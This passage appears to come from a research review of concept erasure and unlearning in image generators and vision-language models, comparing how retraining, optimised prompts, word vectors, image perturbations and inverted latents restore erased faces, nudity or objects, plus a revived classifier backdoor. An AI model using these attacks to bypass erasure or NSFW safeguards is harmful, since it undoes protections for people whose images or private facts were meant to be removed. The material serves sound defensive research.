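| Method and what it edits | People to keep | Forgotten people, no attack | With a context cue | After retraining on 1% of their photographs | After retraining on 25% | After retraining on 200 PACS images |
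|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 81.1 | 77.3 | 89.7 | – | – | – |
| HFRU (vision encoder) | 99.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 15.7 | 96.7 | 0.3 |
| MMUnlearner (selected weights) | 86.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 45.3 | 0.3 |
| RAZOR (parts of the vision encoder) | 40.3 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 78.3 | 95.0 | 13.7 |
| SLUG (one layer) | 21.3 | 4.3 | 32.7 | 87.0 | 97.0 | 11.3 |
| UNDIAL (all weights) | 2.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 14.7 | 96.3 | 27.3 |
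| RMU (all weights) | 40.6 | 46.0 | 79.3 | 77.7 | 92.0 | 71.0 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that current methods often hide knowledge rather than fully remove it. Their results with context cues support this less strongly than the conclusion implies. A cue also helped the original model, by 12 points, and only SLUG and RMU gained more. With both, the cue helped even more with the seven people the model was supposed to remember than with the three it was supposed to forget. The cue therefore seems to have repaired general damage to the model's ability to name faces, as well as reviving its knowledge of those three. It did not affect MMUnlearner or HFRU, which comes from the same research group.

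Retraining had much larger effects. SLUG, the single-layer edit that had removed celebrities from CLIP with little damage to other abilities, lost nearly all its effect after training on about a dozen photographs. The retrained model named the forgotten people more often than the original had, so the training must have done more than undo the edit. The training also raised SLUG's score on the people it was meant to retain from 21% to 82%, although none of them appeared in the photographs. By contrast, MMUnlearner's erasure lasted until the attacker had a quarter of the data.

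Lin and colleagues report that retraining with PACS mostly harmed the recognition of other people and did not restore the forgotten ones. This holds for 1,000 images, but their full results show some recovery at 200. UNDIAL's model went from naming almost nobody to naming 97% of the people it was meant to remember and 27% of those it was meant to forget, so part of its apparent forgetting had been a general failure to name faces. HFRU's model still never gave the forgotten names unprompted, but it confirmed them in 52% of yes-or-no questions, up from 4%.

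Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation*, show that retraining does not always restore an erased concept. They edited only the vision encoder and connector of LLaVA-1.5 to remove the faces of invented people, then retrained the model on 20% of the forgotten images. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about those people rose by 1.3 points, from 29.3% to 30.6%. With MMUnlearner, the most resistant of the useful edits in Lin and colleagues' tests, it rose by 8.3 points, so a method's resistance on one model and dataset may not carry over to another.

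### When relearning shows that something was left

Neither study compared its unlearned models with a retain-only model, one trained only on the data to be kept, and without that comparison fast relearning is hard to interpret. A model that has never seen a beagle but knows many other dogs needs only a few examples to learn the breed. If an unlearned model relearns it equally fast, the speed reflects its general knowledge of dogs. Chen and colleagues therefore give both models the same target data and training budget, and count only substantially greater recovery in the unlearned model as evidence of residual knowledge.

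Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, show why an image classifier edited to forget a class should be compared with one retrained without it. They removed single classes from a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, then used five real images of the missing class to rebuild its entry in the final layer. The retrained classifier went from 0% to an average of 39.6% accuracy on the missing class. One edited with SalUn reached almost the same accuracy, 41.1%, which would look alarming without that comparison. One edited with Bad Teacher reached 88.3%, far more than general knowledge of images can explain.

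To put recovery and side effects in one number, they define a relearning score and subtract the retrained model's score for the same class:

$$\mathrm{RS} = \frac{2R_f R_r}{R_f + R_r}, \qquad \Delta\mathrm{RS} = \mathrm{RS}_{\text{unlearned}} - \mathrm{RS}_{\text{retrained}}$$

$R_f$ is the rise in accuracy on the forgotten class, and $R_r$ is one minus any fall in accuracy on the other classes. In the five-image test, SalUn's highest score for any class was 0.82, but it never exceeded the retrained model's score by more than 0.11. Bad Teacher's highest score was 1.00, and it exceeded the retrained model's score by up to 0.59.

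Comparison with a retrained model can also favour the edit. *UNO* (2025) gave unlearned image generators and a retrained one 50 training steps on 20 examples of the forgotten class. The unlearned models all recovered less than the retrained one on handwritten digits, but more on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide one of the clearest examples of erasure hiding a concept without removing it. They planted a backdoor in a classifier, so that a visual trigger forced a chosen answer, and then suppressed it by editing the last layer. One training step on 120 clean images and 8 containing the trigger brought the backdoor back. After the same step, the trigger almost never worked on a classifier that had never had the backdoor.

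Another way to rule out new learning is to fine-tune the erased model on images without the concept. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that, in language models, harmless data should not restore the target if the model was retrained without it, but tends to restore it if the model was unlearned. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased guns from Stable Diffusion with ESD, then taught the model to draw a particular dog from four photographs. The success rate for guns with ordinary prompts rose from 2% to 24%. Four dog photographs can hardly have taught the model what a gun looks like, so the ability must have survived the edit. The effect was smaller for Unified Concept Editing, where the rate rose only from 8% to 10%, and one of two attacks with optimised prompts became less successful against ESD after the fine-tuning.

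*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) also reports that light fine-tuning restored objects erased by ESD and Unified Concept Editing, with high visual quality. If the fine-tuning images show the object, the model may have learned it anew from them, so the result again needs to be compared with the same fine-tuning of a model trained only on the retained data.

### What an ordinary user can do

Defenders of erasure can accept much of this evidence and still find the edits useful. Pham and colleagues confirm that all seven methods worked when a prompt named the concept, and they describe their own attack as close to white-box and of limited practicality. Someone who types prompts into a website cannot insert a word vector or retrain the model, so an edit that forces an attacker to do either removes the easiest route. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) gives an example from a text-only model, whose score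 on the forgotten material fell from 78.9 to zero. Paraphrased questions, a jailbreak prompt, five forgotten examples in the prompt and compression of the weights did not restore the score, but retraining raised it to 78.2.

This reply is strongest for a hosted service that accepts only text and ordinary images, and much weaker for Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download. Only one person has to find a working vector, because others running the same edited model can reuse it. Pham and colleagues' vectors also worked in prompts that placed the concept in new scenes. Not every recovery needs special access, since a user of the model edited with RAZOR could ask whether a photograph showed a particular person.

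Suppressing a concept may be enough for a company that wants fewer nude images from casual prompts, but it may not be enough for a private person who has asked a company to delete their face, even if no user ever gets past the suppression. Pham and colleagues describe the difference between suppression and removal in terms of probability. Current edits lower $P(x \mid y)$, the probability of a picture $x$ given certain prompts $y$, whereas removal would lower $P(x)$, its probability over all prompts, which is too hard to compute. They suggest training against adversarial prompts as a substitute, but warn of a trade-off, since the edited models that best resisted their attack sometimes produced flawed pictures or ignored the prompt.

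## The view that robustness must be trained into the edit

A more optimistic view builds on Pham and colleagues' suggestion of training against adversarial prompts. Its supporters accept that plain edits are brittle, but they argue that an edit can withstand attacks if, while making it, developers search for the inputs an attacker would choose.

The idea comes from image classification, where adversarial training is the main practical defence against altered images. For erasure, it puts a search inside the forget term:

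$$\min_\theta \left[\, \max_{a \in A} L_f(\theta, a) + \lambda\, L_r(\theta) \,\right]$$

Here $a$ is an altered input and $A$ is the set of alterations the developer plans for. The inner step searches for the input on which the current model forgets the concept least, and the outer step changes the weights so that the model forgets it on that input too. For photographs, $A$ might contain every change of at most 8 levels per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. For prompts, it might contain every change to a few words. The objective does not protect against attacks outside $A$, and in practice the search also misses some inputs within it.

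### AdvUnlearn and the price of robustness

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, made one of the first systematic attempts to apply this to image generators. Their method, AdvUnlearn, combines the forget term of ESD with a search for a prompt $c'$ that undoes the edit:

$$\min_{c'} \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Phi'(z_t, c') - \Phi(z_t, c) \rVert_2^2$$

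A low value means that the edited model $\Phi'$ responds to the altered prompt much as the original model $\Phi$ responded to the plain prompt $c$. Because the attacker and the developer optimise different losses, Zhang and colleagues call this a bi-level problem, a looser version of the min-max objective. One training round has five steps:

1. Freeze the current model and place an extra token with a random vector in front of the concept's prompt.
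2. Adjust that vector in 30 gradient steps to reduce the attack loss above.
3. Compute ESD's forget loss on the altered prompt.
4. Draw five prompts from a list of 243 harmless ones, and add a penalty wherever the edited model's predictions differ from the original's.
5. Update the weights to reduce the total, then attack the new model.

Training an edit takes 1,000 rounds of about 79 seconds each on one graphics card, or nearly 22 hours in total. Using a single attack step cuts each round to 12 seconds but makes the edit weaker.

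Zhang and colleagues measured robustness with UnlearnDiffAtk, a white-box attack that optimises a few tokens of the prompt. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated and real pictures, where lower is better. After ESD had erased nudity, the attack succeeded 73.2% of the time and FID was 18.2. Adding the search alone lowered the success rate to 43.5% but raised FID to 26.5. Adding the harmless prompts as well lowered FID to 19.9 but raised the success rate to 64.8%. The trade-off improved only when they edited the text encoder instead of the denoiser, which gave a success rate of 21.1% and an FID of 19.3.

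The edited encoder also protected other generators without further training. The success rate fell from 95.7% to 16.2% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 90.1% to 61.3% in DreamShaper, a less similar model. But an image input supplied as an inverted latent bypasses the edited text encoder.

In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that adversarial training can still fail if the developer aims the edit at the wrong target. When they used ESD to erase "nudity", the model's predictions changed a lot for "naked" but much less for "sexual" and "erotic". They therefore optimise the target as well, so that the edit covers the whole group of related words. With the new target, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against AdvUnlearn fell from 64.8% to 5.6%. The 64.8% matches the figure Zhang and colleagues give for their weaker version of AdvUnlearn, which edits the denoiser. The gain over their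 main version would be smaller.

### A more thorough search

Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *STEREO*, attribute the remaining failures to incomplete searches for attacks during training. AdvUnlearn's search takes 30 small steps, starting from a random vector placed next to the concept's name. *R.A.C.E* (2024), another early adversarial method, uses a single step of textual inversion. STEREO runs textual inversion for 3,000 steps, so its training includes essentially the attack that Pham and colleagues used.

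STEREO's first stage alternates between erasing the concept from the denoiser and finding a word vector that brings it back. Each round of erasure also targets the vectors found so far. By the end, the model is badly damaged, with an FID of 50.3 compared with 14.1 for the original, yet concept inversion (the textual-inversion attack) still succeeds 54.7% of the time. Srivatsan and colleagues discard this model but keep the vectors.

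In the second stage, they return to the original model and erase the concept once. If $g(p)$ is a scaled version of the push that guidance gives towards prompt $p$, the training target is

$$\Phi'(z_t, q) \leftarrow \Phi(z_t, \varnothing) + g(p_a) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} g(p_i)$$

where $q$ is a prompt for the concept, the $p_i$ are the adversarial prompts that contain the vectors, and $p_a$ is an "anchor" prompt that places the concept in a harmless setting. For parachutes, an anchor might be "parachute in the sky". Pushing towards the anchor and away from "parachute" leaves the sky, so the model learns to keep the background.

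For nudity, concept inversion succeeded against ESD 86.3% of the time. The anchored target reduced this to 46.3% without adversarial vectors, to 8.4% with one and to 4.2% with two. About half of the improvement therefore came from a better erasure objective and half from the adversarial vectors.

The test resembles the training, although Srivatsan and colleagues used different pictures for each. The low rate shows that STEREO resists a kind of attack it was trained against, which is useful but is weaker evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar attacks. Srivatsan and colleagues also acknowledge that the search is slow and that the method may struggle to erase several concepts at once.

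Robust erasure can also reduce image quality and suppress neighbouring concepts. *SuMa* (2025) confirms that STEREO resists concept inversion where AdvUnlearn and *R.A.C.E* do not, but finds that STEREO reduces image quality. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, warn that removing "garbage truck" with a robust method can suppress "tow truck" too.

Saha and colleagues' own "training-free" method, PARSE, computes its edit directly instead of fine-tuning the model. In the cross-attention layers, it takes the directions that belong to the target, subtracts anything they share with concepts to keep, and removes the rest. It still needs to search for adversarial inputs, so it runs textual inversion repeatedly and erases a newly found direction only if enough of it lies outside both the kept concepts and what PARSE has already erased.

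### Robustness without a search

Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues (2026) do not use the search in *BARRIER*. They argue that many edits change the weights too little because large changes damage other knowledge. BARRIER explicitly limits that damage, so it can edit more aggressively where the concept is represented.

To erase nudity, they generate 800 pictures of nude people and 800 of clothed people. They pass the nude pictures through the model, record the inputs to selected layers and find the few directions in which those inputs vary most. The middle 90% of values along each direction define a box in which the edit can act freely. Protected boxes on either side extend to the lowest and highest values seen across both sets of pictures.

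Suppose that an edit changes a layer's weights along these directions by $\Delta W$, and that a protected box has lower corner $a$ and upper corner $b$. With $\Delta W^+$ for the positive entries of $\Delta W$ and $\Delta W^-$ for the sizes of the negative ones, interval arithmetic gives the smallest and largest possible changes in each output:

$$\ell = \Delta W^+ a - \Delta W^- b, \qquad u = \Delta W^+ b - \Delta W^- a$$

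$$\lVert \Delta W z \rVert_2^2 \le \lVert \ell \rVert_2^2 + \lVert u \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the box}$$

Training keeps the right-hand side small, which limits the change at every point in the box, including points that no training image reached. Two further penalties limit changes outside these directions and shifts that affect all inputs alike.

BARRIER therefore addresses the worst case for the knowledge that should be kept, unlike adversarial training, which addresses the worst case for the concept being erased. Miksa and colleagues state that their bound does not guarantee removal of the target, so any evidence of resistance to attack is experimental. With ordinary I2P prompts, a detector found 17 exposed body parts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, down from 743. In Flux.1, a newer generator, the count fell from 605 to 171, while FID worsened from 21.3 to 31.1.

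They then repeated STEREO's attack tests, which use 95 nudity prompts from I2P, and compared BARRIER with Srivatsan and colleagues' published figures. UnlearnDiffAtk and concept inversion need white-box access. Ring-A-Bell is a black-box attack, which Kim and Qi describe as using a genetic algorithm to find prompts without relying on a particular model. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with *R.A.C.E* added from STEREO's results.

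| Model | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | Concept inversion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 74.73 | 90.27 | 90.52 | 94.73 | 14.13 |
| ESD | 3.15 | 43.15 | 35.79 | 86.31 | 14.49 |
| *R.A.C.E* | 3.15 | 30.68 | 11.57 | 83.15 | 20.28 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.05 | 3.40 | 0.00 | 66.31 | 15.84 |
| STEREO | 1.05 | 4.21 | 2.10 | 4.21 | 15.70 |
| BARRIER | 3.15 | 37.89 | 16.84 | 13.68 | 16.61 |

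AdvUnlearn's results show that robustness to one family of attacks need not carry over to another. The method has the best results against both prompt attacks, yet concept inversion brings nudity back in about two-thirds of cases. A developer who ran only the prompt attacks would have concluded that the erasure was nearly complete. Zhang and colleagues' own tests found a smaller gap in the same direction, with attack success rates of 21.1% for UnlearnDiffAtk and 39.4% for concept inversion.

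The two papers' results differ much more for tench, a kind of fish. Under concept inversion, Zhang and colleagues report 24% for AdvUnlearn, while Srivatsan and colleagues report 91%. As with the Safe-CLIP results, it is safest to compare methods within one paper.

UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds against BARRIER nearly three times as often as concept inversion does, whereas AdvUnlearn is more vulnerable to concept inversion. Researchers usually treat concept inversion as the stronger attack because it can use any word vector, so testing only that attack would have made BARRIER look more robust than it is. BARRIER's results also weaken the claim that robustness requires adversarial training, because the method involves no search for adversarial inputs yet resists concept inversion far better than AdvUnlearn does. STEREO's consistently low attack success rates are still the best evidence for including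 such a search.

All three attacks act on prompts or word vectors, not on images given to the generator. The table therefore does not cover attacks that use latents inverted from photographs, which Weng and colleagues' run-time defence IRECE is meant to counter.

### Perturbed photographs in the training

Vision-language models receive images directly, so a search during unlearning can alter the pixels. In *AUVIC*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) train with image perturbations, aiming to make LLaVA-1.5 forget one public figure without forgetting similar people. When they used gradient ascent to erase Donald Trump, the model's recognition of Joe Biden fell to 11%. Balaji and colleagues' CrossInf instead concentrates unlearning on the layers that most affect transfer between text and images.

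AUVIC trains two networks in turn. The first is a small generator with three layers. It takes a photograph's features from a frozen CLIP encoder and produces a perturbation of at most 8/255 per colour value (8 levels on the 0–255 scale), which should make the model recognise the target more strongly. The second is LLaVA, whose vision encoder learns, through small added matrices, to suppress the target in the perturbed photograph. With $\theta$ for LLaVA's trainable weights and $\phi$ for the generator's, the objective is

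$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_x \left[\, L_f + \lambda L_p + \beta L_c \,\right]$$

The forgetting loss $L_f$ penalises LLaVA for giving a high score to the target's name. The preservation loss $L_p$ rewards it for still recognising similar people, and the consistency loss $L_c$ keeps its answers on perturbed and clean photographs close together. AUVIC chooses whom to protect by comparing the target's name with a list of other names and sampling mostly from the closest matches. It compares the names' vectors, so it could miss somebody who merely looks like the target. The training also varies the wording of the questions.

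Chen and colleagues tested AUVIC on a new benchmark, VCUBench, which includes group photographs. After AUVIC, the model failed to name the target in 97.0% of the group photographs that contained them and correctly recognised other people 75.3% of the time, averaged over six targets. After gradient ascent, the figures were 67.7% and 30.1%. Accuracy on science questions with pictures was about 63% for AUVIC and 60% for gradient ascent.

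Training on perturbed photographs made the edit more precise on ordinary ones. With Trump as the target, removing the perturbations from training reduced forgetting from 93.6% to 83.2% and recognition of other people from 83.2% to 60.4%.

Chen and colleagues report no attack on the finished model, either with the trained generator or with an attacker who adapts to the edit, so AUVIC's tests do not show that the edit resists altered photographs. During training, AUVIC's generator has to produce each perturbation in one pass from the original encoder's features. A white-box attack that optimised a new perturbation for each photograph could be much stronger, and might find changes that the generator never produced.

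### Encoders trained to resist perturbations

Adversarial training can also protect an image encoder without erasing anything from it. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, fine-tune CLIP with an existing method called FARE. With $\mathcal{V}_0$ for the original image encoder and $\mathcal{V}$ for the new one, its objective is

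$$\min_{\mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}_x \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert \mathcal{V}_0(x) - \mathcal{V}(x + \delta) \rVert_2^2$$

The inner step finds the perturbation $\delta$ that moves the photograph's vector furthest from its original position, and the outer step pulls the vector back. Training uses unlabelled ImageNet photographs and a budget $\epsilon$ of 4/255. Training doesn't mathematically guarantee that a perturbed photograph's vector will stay near the clean one, even within that budget, and the evidence that it does comes from failed attacks.

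Croce and colleagues tested this on NSFW detection. Their detector compares an image with 1,500 labelled pictures (safe, unsafe or in between) and assigns the label of the closest one. The attacker could use the encoder's gradients but had no access to the labelled pictures. The perturbation budget was 8/255, twice the one used in training. On unaltered unsafe images, ordinary CLIP was right 91.6% of the time and the robust encoder 92.2%. When the attacker tried to make unsafe images look safe, ordinary CLIP's accuracy fell to 4.2% and the robust encoder's to 75.0%.

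This test is more demanding than any used on AUVIC because the attacker used the robust encoder's own gradients. The encoder did less well when the attacker tried to make safe images look unsafe. It labelled 50.6% of them correctly, compared with 1.0% for ordinary CLIP. The training also reduced accuracy on ordinary image classification.

A detector used to clean LAION-5B, a large public set of images and captions, was also vulnerable. It recognised 99.6% of unsafe images before the attack, but only 28.2% when the attacker knew just its CLIP encoder. It recognised none when the attacker also knew its classifier. The robust encoder, which used a much smaller set of labelled images, recognised 82.8% on the same two-way task under the encoder-only attack.

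Such an encoder could complement concept erasure. If it maps a perturbed photograph of a beagle close to the clean one, an edit that works on clean beagles is more likely to work on perturbed ones too. But the two kinds of training could also conflict, because FARE trains the encoder to keep every image close to its original vector, including images of the concept to be erased. A developer might avoid this by erasing the concept first and using the edited encoder as the reference for FARE. Croce and colleagues did not test an encoder with an erased concept, so it is unclear how well the combination would work.

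## Whether adversarially altered images bring an erased concept back

Other researchers have directly tested whether a finished edit withstands altered images, a question the work on AUVIC and robust encoders left open. A small perturbation to the image restored part of what vision-language models had unlearned. Image generators produced the erased concept almost every time when a picture of it was converted into their starting latent. This second result is harder to interpret because the picture itself may supply much of the output.

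### One perturbation for many faces

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a vision-language model that has unlearned private facts about people will state them again when its image input changes slightly. Their "stealthy unlearning attack" (SUA) searches for a single perturbation that works on any photograph. It can change each pixel value by at most 12 levels on the 0–255 scale, compared with a limit of 8 in AUVIC's training, and the altered photographs look almost identical to the originals.

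The tests use invented people. MLLMU-Bench pairs generated faces with profiles and questions about jobs, addresses and hobbies, and CLEAR does the same for fictional authors. Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and Idefics2-8B on all the profiles, then had them unlearn some. They used gradient difference, which adds a retain term to gradient ascent, and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats each forgotten answer as a reply to avoid and is more stable.

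They fitted the perturbation on half of the forget set and tested it on the other half, with 600 examples in each half for MLLMU-Bench and 500 for CLEAR. The fitting made the forgotten answers more probable on both the altered photographs and copies cleaned by a standard noise-removal program. It also kept the model's features for the two versions similar, so that a detector comparing them would detect little difference. The main attack uses white-box access. A "grey-box" version uses only the model's numerical scores for possible outputs, querying the model repeatedly to estimate which changes help.

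For MLLMU-Bench, the table gives the percentage of blanks in the test examples that the model filled in correctly. For CLEAR, it gives a factuality score from 0 to 4, assigned by GPT-4o.

| Test | Unlearned model | With random noise | With SUA, white-box | With SUA, grey-box | Before unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, gradient difference | 3.7% | 4.3% | 20.7% | 7.8% | 56.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, NPO | 7.3% | 9.7% | 22.2% | 12.8% | – |
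| Idefics2 | 5.3% | 6.2% | 23.5% | 8.5% | – |
| LLaVA-1.5 on CLEAR, gradient difference | 0.40 | 0.52 | 1.72 | 1.07 | 3.22 |

After unlearning with gradient difference, the white-box perturbation restored 17 of the 52 percentage points lost, or about a third. On CLEAR, it restored nearly half of the lost factuality score. The grey-box attack restored only about 4 points on MLLMU-Bench, and Zhang and colleagues did not test an attacker who sees only the model's replies. The result therefore matters most for models with public weights.

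Random noise made little difference, as expected if the perturbation's pattern matters and not just its presence. But the noise had a standard deviation of 4 levels, whereas the perturbation could move every pixel by 12, so noise of the same overall size would have been a better control.

Newer unlearning studies also find that mild noise does not bring forgotten facts back. In *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026), adding noise to the photographs slightly lowered a score for leaked information, and rewording the question as well lowered it further. *CAUSE* (2026) tested another edit on 50 forgotten examples and measured the overlap between the replies and the correct answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.13 with altered images and 0.23 with altered text prompts. A developer who tests an edit only with random noise could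 easily conclude that it is robust, even though an optimised perturbation would break it.

### Why success on unseen photographs counts for more

A photograph contains hundreds of thousands of adjustable values, and an optimiser with access to gradients can often make a model produce a chosen sentence whether or not the model contains any information about the subject. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the unlearned model outputs that a man attended the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but with the perturbation it gives the correct answer, the University of Edinburgh. If they had fitted the perturbation to that photograph and that answer, the answer might have come from the perturbation rather than the model.

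The test examples avoid this problem because their answers played no part in the fitting. The perturbation was the same for every photograph, so it could not contain a separate answer for each. Zhang and colleagues also report that perturbations fitted on one, five or ten examples worked well on the test set. A perturbation fitted on one example can contain at most one person's details, so the one-example result is their best evidence that the other details came from the model.

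Some correct answers may still be lucky guesses, because many of the invented people share jobs and hobbies, and a perturbation might make the model give common answers more often. Zhang and colleagues also do not say whether all the questions about one person fell on the same side of the split. A simple check would be to add the perturbation to a blank image or to somebody else's photograph. If the model gave just as many correct answers, it would not be recognising the face.

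*Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning* runs a similar check without an optimised perturbation. On a version of CLEAR, the model's leakage score before unlearning was 50.3 with the right picture, 22.5 with a different picture and 15.5 with a blank one, so part of the score did not depend on seeing the right person. After unlearning, the score was 7.4 with the right picture, 19.0 with a different one and about 13 with a blank one. A model that had never learned who the person was should not score lower with the right picture than with a blank one, so this result suggests that the model still recognises the picture and that the edit steers it away from the answer.

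Results on the retain set make guessing a less likely explanation for SUA's success. For people the model was supposed to remember, the perturbation raised accuracy from 26.3% to 28.7%, a much smaller gain than for the forgotten people. If it had mainly pushed the model towards common answers, it would probably have replaced some correct answers about the retained people with wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the perturbation makes the model follow instructions more closely, which could explain the small general gain.

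Some of the recovery may consist of repairing broken output. When Zhang and colleagues asked the edited model about one woman's hobby, it produced a long row of dashes. With the SUA perturbation added to the image, it correctly said that she was skilled in painting. The edit had stopped the model from answering but had not removed the information. They did not run the harder test of applying SUA to a model trained only on the retain set.

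Their defences also failed. When a program removed noise from each photograph before the model saw it, the attack still reached 19.8%. When a detector refused photographs whose features changed too much after noise removal, it reached 17.7%. The attacker had prepared for both defences by using the same noise-removal program during fitting and adding a term that kept the features similar. Without that term, the detector greatly reduced the attack's success. Defences of this kind can therefore stop an unprepared attacker, but may do little against one who expects them.

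Attacking the question was much less effective than attacking the image. Adding ten optimised tokens to the text raised accuracy to 7.2%, while perturbing the image raised it to 20.7% and combining the two raised it to 21.3%. This does not show that forgotten facts are generally easier to recover through images, because an attacker can change far more values in an image than in ten tokens. Neither unlearning method included adversarial training, so the results are only weak evidence about edits that do, such as AUVIC.

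### Three routes into an image generator

Weng and colleagues tested whether an edited image generator would still produce an erased concept from three kinds of input: a text prompt, a word vector learned from pictures, and a latent inverted from a picture. They edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, Unified Concept Editing and Receler, a fine-tuning method that trains against adversarial prompts. The concepts were the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which include dogs, cars and ships.

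For each class, the unedited model generated 150 reference pictures for the learned vectors and the inverted latents, using five prompts and 30 random starting points. In the white-box tests, the attacker prepares the vector or latent with the edited model, and in the black-box tests with the unedited one. The Concept Reproduction Rate, the percentage of pictures in which an object detector finds the erased concept, was 96.1% for the unedited model with plain prompts.

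| Input to the edited model | ESD | Unified Concept Editing | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompt (Ring-A-Bell) | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned vector, white-box | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Learned vector, black-box | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Learned vector, black-box, noise added to reference pictures | 74.0 | 54.2 | 15.1 |
| Inverted latent, white-box, empty prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
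| Inverted latent, white-box, prompt names the concept | 57.5 | 91.2 | 59.7 |
| Inverted latent, black-box, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Inverted latent, black-box, prompt names the concept | 39.5 | 34.7 | 28.0 |

Adversarial training can give only narrow protection, as it did for Receler. Adversarial prompts and black-box vectors brought the erased concept back no more often than plain prompts did, but an inverted latent with an empty prompt brought it back in 94.4% of pictures. For dogs, the rate rose from 2.0% with a plain prompt to 98.7% with the inverted latent.

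The black-box figures matter for services that keep their edited weights secret but accept latents or invert pictures themselves, since anyone can download the original Stable Diffusion. The attacker does not need the same version that the service edited. When Weng and colleagues inverted the pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and gave the latents to edited copies of version 1.4, the rates were 89.9% for ESD, 78.1% for Unified Concept Editing and 90.5% for Receler.

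Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back*, also found that adversarial images can bring erased concepts back. Their white-box attack, RECALL, pairs the original prompt with an optimised image. Averaged across ten unlearning methods, it succeeded between 73.4% and 97.4% of the time, depending on the task. On one set of nudity prompts, the optimised image succeeded 80.8% of the time, compared with 27.7% for an ordinary reference picture, although the optimised image also contained part of a reference picture.

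### Why an inverted latent gets past the edit

Stable Diffusion can generate pictures without adding any randomness after the first step, in which case each starting latent leads to exactly one picture. Inversion runs that process backwards. With $\Phi'$ for the edited network and $A_t$ and $B_t$ for constants that depend only on the noise schedule, each backward step should satisfy

$$z_t = A_t\, z_{t-1} + B_t\, \Phi'(z_t, \varnothing)$$

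The unknown latent $z_t$ appears on both sides of the equation, so standard inversion gives the network the previous latent $z_{t-1}$ instead. This introduces a small error at every step.

Generation from the inverted latent can use an empty prompt, which leaves classifier-free guidance with no difference to exaggerate:

$$\tilde{\Phi}(z_t, \varnothing) = \Phi'(z_t, \varnothing) + \alpha\,[\Phi'(z_t, \varnothing) - \Phi'(z_t, \varnothing)] = \Phi'(z_t, \varnothing)$$

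Only the unprompted prediction remains, and most edits are designed to leave it unchanged. ESD trains the network to move away from dogs when the prompt contains "dog", and Unified Concept Editing changes how the cross-attention layers respond to that word, so neither has much effect when the word is absent. An edit to the text encoder affects only how the model encodes the empty prompt. The latent already contains the layout of a picture with a dog in it.

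The rates in the table are lower in most tests where the prompt names the concept, which should give the edit something to act on. But much of the drop probably comes from using any prompt at all, because guidance then pushes the picture away from the original. In the white-box tests, the prompt "object" lowered the rates about as much as the concept's name did. With ESD, the rate was 55.7% for "object" and 57.5% for the name, and with Receler it was 56.9% and 59.7%. In the black-box tests, ESD and Receler suppressed the concept more when the prompt named it than when it said "object", so the edit seems to have had some effect there.

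Unified Concept Editing was an exception in the white-box test, where its rate stayed at 91.2% when the prompt named the concept, compared with 47.9% for "object". This is probably because the edit had made the concept's name behave much like an empty prompt, which would not have steered the model toward drawing a dog or removing the one already in the latent.

### A defence that works on the latent

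Weng and colleagues' defence, IRECE, looks for the erased concept in the latent while the model is generating, whatever the prompt says. It works in five steps:

1. The edited model starts denoising as usual and stops at a chosen early step, when the picture is still mostly noise.
2. IRECE uses the model's cross-attention layers to find the areas that respond to the concept's name. It can read them from the edited model or from an unedited copy.
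3. It enlarges the maps from all the layers to a common size and adds them up.
4. It marks every position where the total exceeds a threshold. This gives a mask $M$, which is 1 where the concept seems to be and 0 elsewhere.
5. It replaces the marked part of the latent with fresh random noise $\xi$, and the edited model finishes the picture.

The replacement is

$$z_t^\ast = (1 - M) \odot z_t + M \odot \xi$$

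where $\odot$ multiplies the values position by position. The rest of the latent stays as it was, so the background usually survives. Aeroplanes, birds, deer, ships and trucks mostly disappeared from the example pictures, while something else took the place of cars, cats, dogs, frogs and horses.

If the replacement comes too early, it disrupts the whole picture, and if it comes too late, the model has too few steps left to draw something else convincingly. A low threshold also removes neighbouring objects, while a high one leaves traces of the concept.

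Weng and colleagues' abstract says that IRECE reduces the Concept Reproduction Rate by up to 40% in the hardest setting, a white-box latent with an empty prompt. Their detailed results are better than that:

| Method | Without IRECE | With IRECE | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.9 | 35.1 | 57.7 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 94.9 | 54.5 | 40.5 |
| Receler | 94.4 | 42.2 | 52.2 |

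The remaining rates are higher than those for plain prompts and vary widely between concepts. With Unified Concept Editing, IRECE reduced the rate from 95.3% to 26.7% for trucks, but only from 98.0% to 82.0% for cars.

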